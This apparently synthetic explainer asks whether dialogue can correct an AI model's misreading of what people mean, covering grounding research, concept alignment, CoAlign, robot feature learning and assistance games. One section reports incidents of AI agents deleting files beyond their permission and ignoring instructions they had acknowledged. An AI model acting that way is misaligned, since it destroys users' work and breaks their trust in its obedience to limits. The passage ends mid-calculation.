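# Can Dialogue Correct an AI Model's Misunderstanding of What People Mean?

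## What it means for a model to misunderstand a person

People direct AI systems in ordinary language. The system that answers or acts on a request is usually a language model, a program that has learned to read and write from a very large body of text. An AI agent is a model that can use tools to run commands, edit files and send messages on a person's behalf. Ordinary language leaves a great deal unstated, so a system can carry out a request competently and still produce something the person never wanted. One remedy is conversation, where the system asks questions, the person corrects it, and they go through examples together. How well this works depends a good deal on what went wrong.

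Suppose an office worker tells an assistant to "delete the old reports" in a shared folder. "Old" could mean drafts that a later version has replaced (reading A) or everything from before a certain date, replaced or not (reading B). The two readings agree about many of the files. Under either one, the assistant would delete a first draft from years ago and keep last week's final version. But it would delete last week's first draft only under A, and the final version of a years-old report only under B. If the worker meant A and the assistant acts on B, it deletes the archive of final reports and leaves the recent replaced drafts in the folder.

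Researchers now test how agents handle ambiguous requests. *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)* (2026) includes a test that asks an agent to delete the large files that are causing lag, though a large file may well be essential. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 2,208 instructions for routine software operations and varied how clearly each one specified the action, its object and its scope. The vaguer instructions use phrases such as "the old one" that fit several candidates. Across five pairings of model and agent software, the agent changed the wrong thing or went further than the task required in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the runs in which it acted. These results show that agents often go ahead when an instruction is ambiguous, but they don't measure how often such errors happen in offices, because most of the instructions were deliberately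 vague and the researchers had switched off the step at which a person approves each command.

### Four causes of one wrong result

Suppose the worker opens the folder and finds the wrong files gone. The simplest explanation is that the assistant lacked a piece of information. It can handle both senses of "old", but nothing available to it shows that the worker means A. The instruction is underspecified, which means that it fits several different intentions. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) treats a request as underspecified when the words, plus everything else the agent has to go on, don't determine a single course of action. The same four words could therefore be clear in a folder where every file dates from this month. In a failed shopping task from *AgentRx* (2026), a study of why agents fail, the customer's instructions call for a black lamp,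 and the shop sells several. There is no disagreement about what "black" or "lamp" means, but the instructions don't determine which lamp to buy.

According to *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people do not leave such things out at random, because they often skip what seems obvious to them. A worker who has spent the morning sorting drafts will not think to mention them. The effect of an omission also depends on which part of the request is missing. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents with a vague or absent goal had a task completion rate 57.2 percentage points lower than agents with full instructions, partly because some of them paused to ask for what they needed. When the gap was in a constraint (a limit on how to do the job), the completion rate fell by only 2.1 points, but compliance with the constraints fell by 73 points. An agent that never receives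 a constraint such as "Leave anything the lawyers may want" will still finish the job, and the result will look complete.

The two sides may instead hold different concepts. Suppose the worker had written "delete the superseded drafts". The worker counts a draft as superseded once a manager has signed off the final version, while the assistant counts any file that has a later save. If the assistant asks whether the worker means superseded drafts, the worker will sincerely say yes, and the assistant will still delete the wrong files. The intended concept is the category or rule the person has in mind, and it shows in how that person would judge particular files. *A Review of Verbal and Non-Verbal Human-Robot Interactive Communication* (2014) gives an early example from robotics. A person refers to a turquoise object as blue, but the robot's colour classifier has learned to classify turquoise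 as green, so the robot replies that no such object exists. A human helper who saw no better match on the table would have accepted the turquoise object as "blue" for the moment and carried on.

These two causes are not sharply distinct, since one could also call the manager's sign-off a missing fact. In practice, they differ in whether anything prompts a question. "Old" has two familiar readings that an assistant can list, while the meaning of "superseded" seems clear to both the person and the assistant, so neither has a reason to ask about it.

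Another possibility is that the worker has not decided. They said "old" with a messy folder in mind and never considered what to do with a ten-year-old annual report. Abbaschian (2026), in *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection*, distinguishes speakers who start talking before their meaning has settled from those who have a settled meaning but choose words that allow another. An observer can usually tell that a speaker was undecided only afterwards, when the speaker revises heavily or gives explanations that contradict each other. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes a system that deliberately allows for undecided users. A user names a value, such as respectfulness, and comments on varied examples of an agent's behaviour. The designers intend the user's idea of respectfulness to shift along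 the way, and they call this stage a "preference construction loop".

Finally, the assistant may understand the request and do something else. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing their access to files. In 130 reports, the agent's action did not match what the user intended. Some agents deleted files that the user wanted to archive, and one that had permission to delete only the files it had created deleted all the project's code. In 38 reports, the agent ignored an instruction, in some cases after acknowledging it. In another 27, which the researchers count among the 130, the agent made a mistake using a tool. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" but did not mark the character as part of a name, so it deleted the user's home directory.

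These complaints show what happened to the files but rarely why. An agent that deletes files when it should archive them may have misread the request, or read it correctly and taken a shortcut, so only the ignored instructions and the tool slips clearly belong under this heading. In another 28 reports, the instruction had dropped out of the agent's working memory during a long session, so the problem was again missing information. Strictly speaking, an agent that understands a request and then departs from it has not misunderstood anyone, and Abbaschian sets aside cases in which a listener understands a message and then rejects it. But the worker finds the same files missing either way, and has to work out which problem occurred before choosing a remedy.

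### Measuring the gap

A common measure makes it possible to compare remedies. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, treat what a person wants as a function f. Give it a case x, and f(x) is the judgment that person would make. In the folder, x is a file and f(x) is "delete" or "keep". The model has its own function, f̂, which depends on the specification the person supplied, whether that was one sentence, a set of labelled examples or the transcript of a long talk. The specification error is the average disagreement between the two over new cases:

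specification error = E_x |f(x) − f̂(x)|

E_x is the average over the cases the model will encounter. If "delete" is 1 and "keep" is 0, the difference is 1 where the person and the model disagree and 0 elsewhere, so the error is the proportion of cases on which they disagree. If the worker means A and the assistant follows B, the error is the proportion of files that are superseded or older than the date, but not both.

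Because of that last phrase, the error can be zero even when the worker and the assistant have different rules. In a folder where every superseded draft predates the cut-off and no final version does, A and B pick out the same files. The difference will show up with the first final version that predates the cut-off. So a low error is weak evidence of a shared concept unless the set of cases includes some where the candidate concepts give different results.

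The average also treats losing an archive and failing to delete a draft as equal mistakes unless someone weights them. Abbaschian addresses this with a threshold. A gap between what a speaker meant and what a listener understood counts as a misunderstanding only when it would lead the listener to a different action, commitment or conclusion from the one the speaker wanted. A deeper problem is that the formula assumes f is already defined. If a worker has not decided what to do with ten-year-old annual reports, f(x) has no value yet for those files, and the model has nothing to match.

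Li and colleagues try to minimise the sum of the error and the time and mental effort a person spends producing the specification. Elicitation, which means drawing out a person's wishes or concepts through questions, examples or discussion, is therefore worthwhile only if it reduces error by more than it adds effort. People talking to each other face much the same trade-off between error and effort.

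### How people repair misunderstandings

Misunderstandings are routine in human conversation. Noticing and correcting them is called repair. Abbaschian cites a survey of twelve languages in which speakers began a repair about once every 1.4 minutes. The most influential account of how repair works comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark and his collaborators, and is based on a simple game.

In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) seated two students at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each had the same twelve cards showing tangrams, abstract black figures made of seven basic shapes. One student, the director, had the cards in a fixed order and had to get the other, the matcher, to arrange theirs in the same order by talking alone. Eight pairs played six rounds each, with the same figures in a new order every time. The figures have no names, so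 the pairs had to find some. One director first described a figure as a person ice skating with two arms stuck out in front, and by the fourth round called it "the ice skater". On average, directors used 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the last, and their turns at speaking fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. The students placed only 2 percent of the figures wrongly.

Practice alone could explain some of that shortening, but probably not all of it, because in earlier experiments with similar games, speakers shortened their descriptions much less when they talked into a tape recorder. The transcripts also show the listener helping to shape the descriptions. After the director presents one, the matcher may accept it, often just by saying "okay" and moving on. Otherwise she hesitates, asks for more, adds a detail for the director to confirm, or offers a description of her own.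 One director struggled with a figure that seemed to be carrying something like an upside-down hat. The matcher offered "the guy that's pointing to the left again?", and the director took up her phrase and used it in the next round. The two repeat this process until both accept a description. They aim for a mutual belief that the listener has understood, in the paper's words, "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", rather than for perfect understanding.

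*Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) extends the account to conversation in general. Common ground is what the parties know and know that they share, and grounding is the exchange of signals by which they add to it. Speakers look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as a nod, an "uh huh", continued attention or a next remark that makes sense as a reply, rather than assuming it because no one complains. How well they need to be understood depends on the purpose. Someone who asks where you live in order to drive there needs a more precise answer than someone making small talk at a party, and deleting files presumably requires more precision than listing them.

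The same account explains why people make rough requests like "delete the old reports." Speakers and listeners try to keep down their combined work, and a rough phrase that the listener can query often takes less work than a perfect one. Between colleagues, the request is a reasonable way to start. The colleague asks "the drafts?", the worker nods, and the matter is settled in a few seconds. An assistant that deletes the files without asking also shows how it understood the request, but only after the files are gone.

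Grounding can also fail without the speaker noticing. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs point out that a listener who carries on may have misunderstood without knowing it, or may be pretending to understand, since asking for clarification can offend the speaker or make the listener look slow. Typing makes grounding harder. Clark and Brennan note that people at keyboards cannot time an "okay" precisely and lose tone of voice and facial expression, although they can reread the conversation. An AI system may also give all the right signs of understanding by repeating the person's words, which is why Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, look for common ground in what the partners do together as well as in how they talk.

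### Why "fair" needs more discussion than "lamp"

Gandolfi, Pickering and Garrod (2022) argue in *Mechanisms of alignment* that abstract words are harder to agree on than words like "lamp", because they don't refer to things people can look at together. Their main example is "freedom", but the same is true of "fair", whose meaning varies with personal experience, culture and the occasion. People also dispute what it means. Two managers can each call a pay scale fair, mean different things, and both be reasonable. On this account, speakers more often sense that they don't fully understand abstract words, so they compare views, comment on each other's remarks and negotiate a meaning that suits their purpose. Zhang, Sun and Guo (2026), in *A Taxonomy of Conceptual Alignment in Human-Robot Dialogue*, apply a similar idea to machines and treat agreement on concepts as something both sides build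 by adjusting to each other.

In an opinion piece, Gandolfi and colleagues see the tangram game as a small model of this process, because the figures lack conventional names and several descriptions would fit each one. The comparison is weak in one respect. The game has right answers, and the experimenters checked the order of the cards after each round and told the students about any mismatch. Two people who settle on a meaning for "fair" have no such check, and may find out that they differ only when they disagree about a new case. "Old" falls somewhere in between, since the worker can point to a file but not to the rule that makes it old.

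### Five views of what conversation can do

Researchers who agree that the assistant deleted the wrong files still disagree about whether talking would have prevented the mistake. They hold roughly five views.

- Concept alignment, which means getting a system to divide up the world as the people it works with do, has to come before value alignment, which means getting it to pursue what people want or hold to be right.
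- The person already holds the missing information, and the model should obtain it with a clarifying question before or during the task.
- People often work out what they mean only while they talk, so a conversation helps to form the wish that it seems to uncover.
- No conversation can guarantee a shared meaning, because two parties can agree on every case they have discussed and still divide on the next.
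- Today's models already understand most of what people ask of them, and the fault lies elsewhere, in what they go on to do.

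## The view that concepts must be aligned before values

An assistant and an office worker might both want a tidy folder in which nobody loses work, but the assistant could still delete the wrong files because the two disagree about which files are "superseded". *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) argues more generally that what people value, and even what they can value, depends on the concepts they are using at the time to make sense of the world. A system that tries to learn their values without working out those concepts will credit them with wishes they never had. Suppose someone waiting to cross a busy road is standing in the bike lane. An observer who assumes this person knows about bike lanes may have to conclude that they want a bicycle to hit them.

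A companion paper by Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), *Concept Alignment*, adds cases in which differences in concepts get in the way of agreement on values. A young child who watches someone pour equal amounts of juice into a short, wide glass and a tall, thin one will believe that the tall glass contains more. The child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly but still disagree about how, because the child has no concept of volume yet. One image classifier learned to attach the label "wolf" to the snow in the background of wolf photographs, and it would have seemed accurate until someone showed it a dog in snow. The paper draws on the philosopher W. V. O. Quine's point that two speakers can use the same word with different meanings, and concludes that fluent English doesn't prove that a model has human concepts.

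### Inferring a goal from behaviour

The 2023 paper states the problem in terms of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods for inferring people's goals from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and the program searches for the behaviour with the highest total score. The inverse version starts with the behaviour and searches for the R that would explain it. A system that has watched someone avoid spinach at home can infer that they dislike it and predict that they will avoid it in a restaurant too. Only copying their movements would give the system little guidance in the restaurant.

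The inference uses Bayes' rule:

P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) P(R) / P(ζ)

Here ζ (zeta) is the observed behaviour, a list of situations and the action the person took in each. P(R) is how plausible the reward function R was before anyone saw the behaviour, and P(ζ | R) is how probable the behaviour would be for a person with reward function R. The observer calculates P(ζ | R) by working out how likely a competent planner with that reward function would be to take each of the person's actions, then multiplying those probabilities together. Dividing by P(ζ) makes the probabilities of the candidate reward functions add up to one.

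Nobody can plan without some idea of where each action leads. The true rules are the transition function, T, and standard methods assume that the person plans with T. People often plan with something simpler, because leaving out detail saves effort. Rane and colleagues call this simplified picture a construal, write it T̃ ("T-tilde"), and infer it together with the reward:

P(R, T̃ | ζ) = P(ζ | R, T̃) P(R, T̃) / P(ζ)

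The first term on the right is now the probability that someone with reward R would behave this way if they believed the world worked according to T̃.

Their main example is a walker called Alice who wants a cup of coffee. She strongly prefers a family bakery to a fast-food place where she would have to queue and overpay. But buildings enclose the bakery on all sides, and the only way in is through one that happens to be unlocked. Alice doesn't know that, so she goes to the fast-food place. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that she always goes to the place she prefers if she thinks she can reach it. There are four possibilities:

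| Alice prefers | She knows the building is unlocked | Where she goes |
|---|---|---|
| Bakery | Yes | Bakery |
| Bakery | No | Fast food |
| Fast food | Yes | Fast food |
| Fast food | No | Fast food |

The standard observer considers only the two rows in which Alice knows about the building, so when it sees her walk to the fast-food place, it concludes with certainty that she prefers it. The joint observer can rule out only the first row. If all four rows were equally likely initially, the probability that she prefers the bakery falls from one half to one third. Joint inference therefore avoids the confident mistake, but it can't find the right answer from a single walk. If on another day Alice starts from a place where she can see a clear route to the bakery, and takes it, the joint observer can rule out both rows in which she prefers fast food, leaving only the second row. Asking her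 which place she likes better would settle her preference sooner, but the method doesn't allow the observer to ask questions.

"Before values" describes this procedure only loosely, because the observer weighs pairs of Alice's possible pictures of the city and tastes in coffee, rather than settling the picture first. Her picture is wrong, so the observer shouldn't adopt it. A helpful assistant would keep track of both her picture and the real city, so that it could mention the open door. Alice also lacks a fact about a building, which in the office example would count as missing information rather than a different concept. In the equations, either one is a difference between T and T̃.

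### How much the mistake could cost

The paper also gives a limit on how much a learner can lose by ignoring construals. The loss is the difference in total reward, on the real task, between what a learner achieves if it allows for the person's construal and what it achieves if it assumes the person knows T:

loss ≤ [γ · |R|max / (1 − γ)²] × max ‖T − T̃‖₁

γ is the discount, the factor by which a reward shrinks in importance for each step of delay, and |R|max is the largest reward, positive or negative, for a single action. The last term measures the mismatch. For each situation and action, it compares the real probabilities of what happens next with the probabilities in the person's picture, adds up the differences, and takes the worst case. A person who thinks a door opens 95 percent of the time, when in fact it always opens, has a mismatch of 0.1 (0.05 too little on "opens" and 0.05 too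 much on "stays shut"). With a discount of 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1, the bound is

0.9 × 1 / (0.1)² × 0.1 = 9

If rewards run from 0 to 1, the maximum total reward with that discount is 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10. In the worst case, then, a slight misjudgement about a door could lose nearly all of that reward. Much of this potential loss comes from the weight that a discount of 0.9 gives to future rewards. With a discount of 0.5, the same misjudgement could lose at most 0.2 out of a possible 2.

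The actual loss may be far below the upper bound. If the door leads nowhere that Alice wants to go, the loss is zero even though the mismatch is just as large. The bound is also uninformative when the misunderstanding is big. Alice treats an open building as completely impassable, which is the largest possible mismatch, 2. With the same discount and rewards, the bound is then 180, eighteen times the largest possible loss.

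### Mazes and watchers

To see whether such losses occur in practice, Rane and colleagues turned the city into three grid mazes. Dark blue blocks stand for locked buildings, and light blue notches in the blocks are gaps that a walker can use. Each simulated walker either knows about the notches or treats every block as solid, and prefers either a pink goal or a yellow one, which gives four kinds of walker. The hard case is the walker that prefers pink and ignores the notches, because it can reach the pink goal in only one of the three mazes and settles for yellow in the other two. The standard method wrongly inferred, with high confidence, that this walker preferred yellow. The joint method correctly inferred that it preferred pink, and did as well as the standard method on the walkers that knew about the notches. This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence, since the researchers programmed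 the walkers to simplify the maze in exactly the way the joint method allows for. They acknowledge that real settings have countless more features and that a hard-coded list of construals would not be enough.

They then showed the same walks to 100 people and asked whether each walker realised that the notches were passable and whether it preferred pink. The instructions warned participants that some walkers might not be paying attention to the notches, but only 70 percent judged the preference correctly in the hard case, compared with 98 or 99 percent in the other three. People's answers correlated at 0.970 with those of the joint method and at 0.757 with those of the standard one, although each figure rests on four scenarios.

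Neither experiment involved any conversation. The observers, human and machine, watched silently and drew conclusions, so the results support the claim that concepts matter in reading behaviour without testing whether talk can bring concepts together. *Concept Alignment* is where Rane and colleagues turn to talk. People fine-tune their concepts as they interact, they argue, and a listener who pictured a red apple can switch at once on hearing that the speaker meant a green one. They are less satisfied with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rank a model's outputs and developers train the model towards the ones people prefer. It works on behaviour, and nobody knows exactly how the rankings affect the concepts behind it. They want systems that can check and adjust shared concepts in conversation, though they also consider language insufficient without sight and other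 senses. (Those who think today's models already have most human concepts would dispute that.)

### CoAlign: teaching a concept case by case

One way to align a concept deliberately is for a person to teach it through examples, with the program selecting which examples to discuss. *Collaborative Alignment of NLP models*, by Khani and Ribeiro, introduced a tool called CoAlign that does this, at the 2023 NeurIPS machine-learning conference. CoAlign works with classifiers, which sort text into categories such as positive, negative and neutral. The paper treats a concept as a set of inputs matched with the right answers. For example, under the concept "Religion does not connote sentiment", a classifier should label "I'm Muslim" as neutral.

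Adding neutral sentences about religion to the training data can teach this, but the classifier may instead learn the shortcut that every sentence with a religious word is neutral, and so label "I love Islam" as neutral. The user can't easily prevent this, because few people can list all the boundaries of a concept before they start.

CoAlign begins with a handful of sentences that the user has labelled. It trains a small local model on that concept alone, while a global model learns from the original data together with every concept taught so far. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, then writes more sentences like the user's. The program picks some to show the user, and the chance of picking a sentence x is proportional to the disagreement between the two models:

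|f̂(x) − f̂ᵢ(x)|

where f̂ is the global model and f̂ᵢ the local model for concept i. The user discards any sentence that falls outside the concept and labels the rest, and both models train on the result. The loop repeats until the generator stops turning up disagreements.

Disagreement between the models is useful because at least one of them must be wrong. In a trial on sentiment about Islam, the global model classed "Alice practices Islam daily" as negative, and the local model classed "Alice is a radical Islamist" as neutral. The user corrected both labels. The two models can also share a mistake, so CoAlign sometimes picks a sentence they agree on, though less often as the teaching goes on.

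Khani and Ribeiro illustrate interference between old and new material with a model small enough to work out by hand. Each input is a list of three numbers. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. If several sets of weights fit the data, it uses the set whose squares have the lowest sum. In the new concept, the first two numbers are always equal. From one example, (1, 1, 0) with the answer 2, the local model learns the weights (1, 1, 0) and so ignores the third number. The global model must also fit an older example, (0, 1, 1) with the answer 2, so it learns the weights (2/3, 4/3, 2/3). For the input (0, 0, 1), the local model predicts 0 and the global model predicts 2/3. If the user confirms that 0 is right, the global weights become (0, 2, 0), which fit all three examples.

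The same thing happens between concepts, as when teaching a model about religion undoes an earlier lesson that sentences of the form "I love X" are positive. Whenever someone adds a concept, CoAlign therefore checks the new global model against the local models for all the earlier concepts, and asks for more labels only where it finds a new disagreement. This is similar to regression testing in software, which checks that a change has not broken a feature that used to work. A clash can even help, because the model has to find a better way to recognise a concept. For example, a model that recognises bananas by their yellow colour will do well only until another user teaches it about corn.

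Khani and Ribeiro mainly compared CoAlign with AdaTest, an earlier tool that also used GPT-3 but did not check for interference. They took two concepts about when questions are duplicates, trained one model on the first concept and another on both, and labelled 50 sentences on which the models disagreed. Adding the second concept made 24 previously right answers wrong with AdaTest's data and 7 with CoAlign's. For another pair of concepts, the figures were 18 and 9. They also tested CoAlign on badly skewed product reviews, in which every mention of "battery life" was positive and every mention of "my skin" was negative, with a second classifier standing in for the user. After five rounds, CoAlign reached 94.5 percent accuracy on reviews without the skew, compared with 80.7 percent when the same number of skewed reviews were added at random. Choosing examples by disagreement was only slightly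 better than a standard method that picks the cases where a model's predictions are least certain, at 91.9 against 91.6 percent in one test with two concepts.

Only four people used the tool, for five to seven rounds each, and all four reported that the model came closer to what they meant. But as the sentences moved towards the edge of the concept, all four reached cases where they could no longer say what the right label was. CoAlign has no way to handle these cases because it assumes that a single correct labelling exists. For the same reason, it can't settle a dispute between two users who want different labels.

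### When the concept is still moving

Later work dropped that assumption. Wang, Stretcu and colleagues (2025), in *Agile Deliberation*, interviewed five content moderators and found that they typically start with a rough definition and refine it by looking for borderline images. Their system supports this process. For a concept such as "healthy food", it first proposes sub-concepts, perhaps fresh fruit inside the definition and fried fast food outside it, and the user keeps, moves or discards them. It then finds images near the boundary, such as salads with creamy sauces, and explains in a sentence why each is ambiguous, and the user labels them. When the user's label differs from the system's, the user gives a brief reason, such as "too much cream in this salad; a light drizzle can be in-scope". The system uses the reason to propose several new definitions and keeps the one that best reproduces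 the user's labels so far.

Here the user teaches the system a written definition, which a model that handles both images and text then follows. People can read and edit this definition, which they couldn't do with CoAlign's local models. The system also chooses examples differently. Image-and-text models are often confident about images that people find ambiguous, so it looks for cases that are borderline in meaning rather than cases where a model's score is close to even. In eighteen 90-minute sessions, the resulting classifiers scored 7.5 percent higher than ones built on an automatic breakdown of the concept, and more than 3 percent higher than ones whose definitions people had worked out by hand. The score is F1, which penalises both missed images and wrongly included ones. The smaller gap is the fairer measure of what the dialogue added, because the people in that comparison were also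 thinking about their concept.

Both systems sort things into categories, but many requests to current models are for something new. *Alignment Games* (Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer, 2026) gives the example of a poster that should be "visually appealing for a five-year-old". One person pictures bright colours and cartoons, another pictures bold shapes and very little text, and both fit the description. A client who receives cartoons and replies "make it less childish" may get different colours on a poster that is just as cluttered. The paper suggests that the system state its interpretation, so that the client can correct the interpretation instead of the poster. The client might point out that the amount of text matters, or say that the poster should feel more like a children's museum than a birthday party.

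The framework draws on earlier research and worked examples, and doesn't include a trial showing that these moves succeed. But it challenges the idea that concepts come first. Subramonyam and colleagues treat a person's concept of an appealing poster as including priorities, such as readability over novelty, so the concept already contains some of the client's values. They also don't require the two sides to have identical concepts, only that any remaining difference not matter for the task.

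### Robots with a missing feature

Robotics gives the view its most literal form. Engineers often write a robot's reward as a weighted sum of features, which are measurable aspects of the task:

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + … + θₖφₖ(s)

For a robot carrying a cup of coffee, φ₁ might be how upright the cup is and φ₂ its height above the table, and the weights θ reflect how much the person cares about each. If the distance to a laptop is not among the features, no choice of weights can express a wish to keep coffee away from the laptop. *Aligning Human and Robot Representations* (Bobu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) therefore argues that designers must explicitly align a robot's features with what people care about, in addition to teaching it the task.

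A method from a year earlier, described in *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022), does this in two separate stages. First, a robot that detects a missing feature asks the person to teach it. The person places the robot's arm above the laptop and moves it away until the distance feels comfortable. The feature's value is supposed to fall steadily along this path, so the robot can learn by comparing any two points on it, and the person doesn't have to supply numerical values. The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations or corrections. It needed less data than a robot that learned features and weights at once, and its reward carried over better to new situations. The advantage was less clear when novices taught every feature from scratch in a simulation.

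A feature can also be on the robot's list without the robot learning how much a person cares about it. Someone demonstrating how to carry coffee concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes the laptop at varying distances. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) show in *Robots That Know What to Ask* why the robot can't tell whether this person cares about the laptop. In their model of demonstrations, each feature counts in proportion to βᵢθᵢ, where θᵢ is how much the person cares about it and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. If either is zero, the product is zero and the demonstrations look the same. This is another form of Alice's problem, since an observer can't tell indifference from inattention by watching.

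Their robot looks for features that vary widely between demonstrations, uses a language model to filter out irrelevant ones, and then says which feature it is unsure about: "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop." It then asks for new demonstrations that address that feature. In a study with 12 people and a real robot arm, the learned reward improved by 0.021 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the robot named the feature. It worsened by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when people first watched the robot carry out the task. The effects are small, and the robot always named the right feature because the researchers had set it up to do so. Still, people could work out what the robot had misunderstood from its one-sentence explanation but not from watching its behaviour.

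In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the same team replaced the extra demonstrations with questions. The robot shows two motions that differ in the feature it is unsure about, tells the person what to look at, and asks which motion is better. In simulation, targeting the questions this way improved the result by an average of 13 percent after five questions, compared with a standard method of choosing them. In a study of 12 people, targeting the questions and explaining them each improved the learned reward, and doing both improved it more. Answering was far less physically demanding than guiding an arm by hand had been for an earlier group, though the overall workload was not clearly lower. However, when a simulated person had neglected only one feature, the explanations helped at first and then held learning back, because answers focused on that feature gave no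 information about how to balance it against the others. One participant in the study was unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over everything else.

In both studies the robot chose from a list of features it already had, so it could not have asked about a missing one. Language models can extend the list. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024) used GPT-4o to propose features that a robot lacked. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) goes further with FLEX, a system that edits the list in response to spoken-style corrections. When someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", FLEX adds the distance to the laptop, widens that feature to cover other electronics, and drops an irrelevant feature about a wooden bowl. It then learns the weights from demonstrations. The problem is to find the most probable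 pair of features and weights given what the person has done, P(Φ, θ | D). This has the same form as P(R, T̃ | ζ), except that the robot can also use what the person says as evidence about the features. FLEX does not use words as evidence about the weights, so it would not learn from "stay even further away from the laptop" that distance should count for more.

In simulated navigation tasks that called for all three kinds of edit, FLEX scored 0.99 on a scale where 1 is the best possible behaviour. The 2024 method, which can only add features, scored 0.69. In a study with 12 people who typed their own corrections, participants also rated FLEX as better at understanding their intent than two simpler methods. But the researchers had assigned the participants sensible preferences in advance, such as keeping coffee away from electronics. FLEX relies on a language model's common sense to decide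 how far a correction should extend, and the researchers report that this fails when a preference is personal or counterintuitive. For example, someone who worries about a laptop only because it holds the sole copy of a thesis, and not about the phone beside it, would get a robot that avoids both.

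## The view that the person holds missing information and the model should ask

Many researchers think of misunderstanding mainly as a lack of information about what the person wants. The person has that information, so the model should ask for it instead of guessing. For example, a robot that can't tell whether someone is worried about every device on the desk or only the laptop that holds their thesis could ask them. But questions take time and attention, and an assistant that checks every detail saves people little work. The model should therefore ask only when the answer is likely to improve the result enough to justify the time and attention.

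### A game in which only the person knows the goal

The formal version of this view goes back to *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016). The paper argues that inverse reinforcement learning, the family of methods that would infer Alice's goal from her walk, has two flaws as a basis for a helpful robot. First, a robot that watches someone get coffee in the morning may learn the goal of having coffee itself, when its goal should be for the person to have coffee. Second, the standard method assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them, and making coffee efficiently is a poor way to teach someone else to make it. A good teacher explains the steps and shows where the spare coffee is, and a good pupil asks what the button with the steam symbol does.

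Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replaced the watching with a game for two players, a human and a robot. Let θ (theta) stand for what the human wants. The human knows θ, while the robot knows only how likely each possible θ is. In each round both players act, both see what the other did, and both receive the same reward:

R(s, a_H, a_R; θ)

Here s is the state of the world, a_H is the human's action and a_R is the robot's. Because the robot's reward is the human's actual reward, the robot gains from learning about θ and the human gains from teaching it. Nobody has to program either behaviour as a separate goal. Researchers now call these games assistance games.

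In one of the paper's examples, a human makes two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the human, and a staple is worth 1 − θ. Suppose θ is 0.52, so the human slightly prefers paperclips. Working alone, the human would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that treats this as an ordinary demonstration learns only that θ is above one half. If all values were equally likely initially, its best estimate is 0.75, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to the human. If the human had instead made one of each, at a loss of 0.04, a robot that expected to be taught could have inferred that the human was nearly indifferent and made 50 of each, worth 50. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that acting as if the robot weren't there is not the best policy for the human.

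Finding the best pair of strategies takes a great deal of computation. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cut the computation by an exponential factor, using the fact that the human already knows everything the robot is trying to find out. Even so, assistance games stayed small for years, with fewer than 20 possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, moved to the block-building game Minecraft, where an assistant helps someone build one of more than 10^400 possible houses without having seen the plan. The assistant learns to predict both the finished house and the human's next move, and uses these predictions to plan its own moves.

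With a simulated builder, the assistant did about 26 percent of the building and cut the builder's actions from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human helper. They were impressed that the assistant removed the remaining misplaced blocks after they broke one or two. However, the players and the assistant communicated only through building, and the players knew exactly what they wanted because they had a particular house to copy. So far, Laidlaw and colleagues have only proposed training language models in the same way, with chat messages as the moves. They argue that reinforcement learning from human feedback discourages questions because it rewards each reply separately, so a model gets no credit for a question that leads to a better answer later.

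The premise that the human knows the goal has hardly changed since 2016. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) calls it critical that the human knows the objective and the robot initially doesn't. In *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) show that what an assistant can learn depends on whether the human's wishes are fixed in advance. They study two partners who play many rounds without a common language, and give the first efficient learning methods with a guarantee. In the long run, the pair gets at least 63 percent (1 − 1/e) of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have gotten. No efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture about computation is false. The human's wishes may differ from round to round, but the whole sequence has to be fixed before play begins. If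 an adversary can choose each wish in response to earlier rounds, there are fundamental limits on what an assistant can learn. People are not adversaries, but the guarantee doesn't cover someone whose wishes change because of the conversation.

### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the assistant in the shared folder has to "delete the old reports" and gives probability p to reading A, on which "old" means drafts that a later version has replaced. Deleting the right files is worth 10, deleting the wrong ones is worth −40, and a question costs 1. The worker will answer reliably. Then:

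value of acting on A = 10p − 40(1 − p) = 50p − 40

value of asking = 10 − 1 = 9

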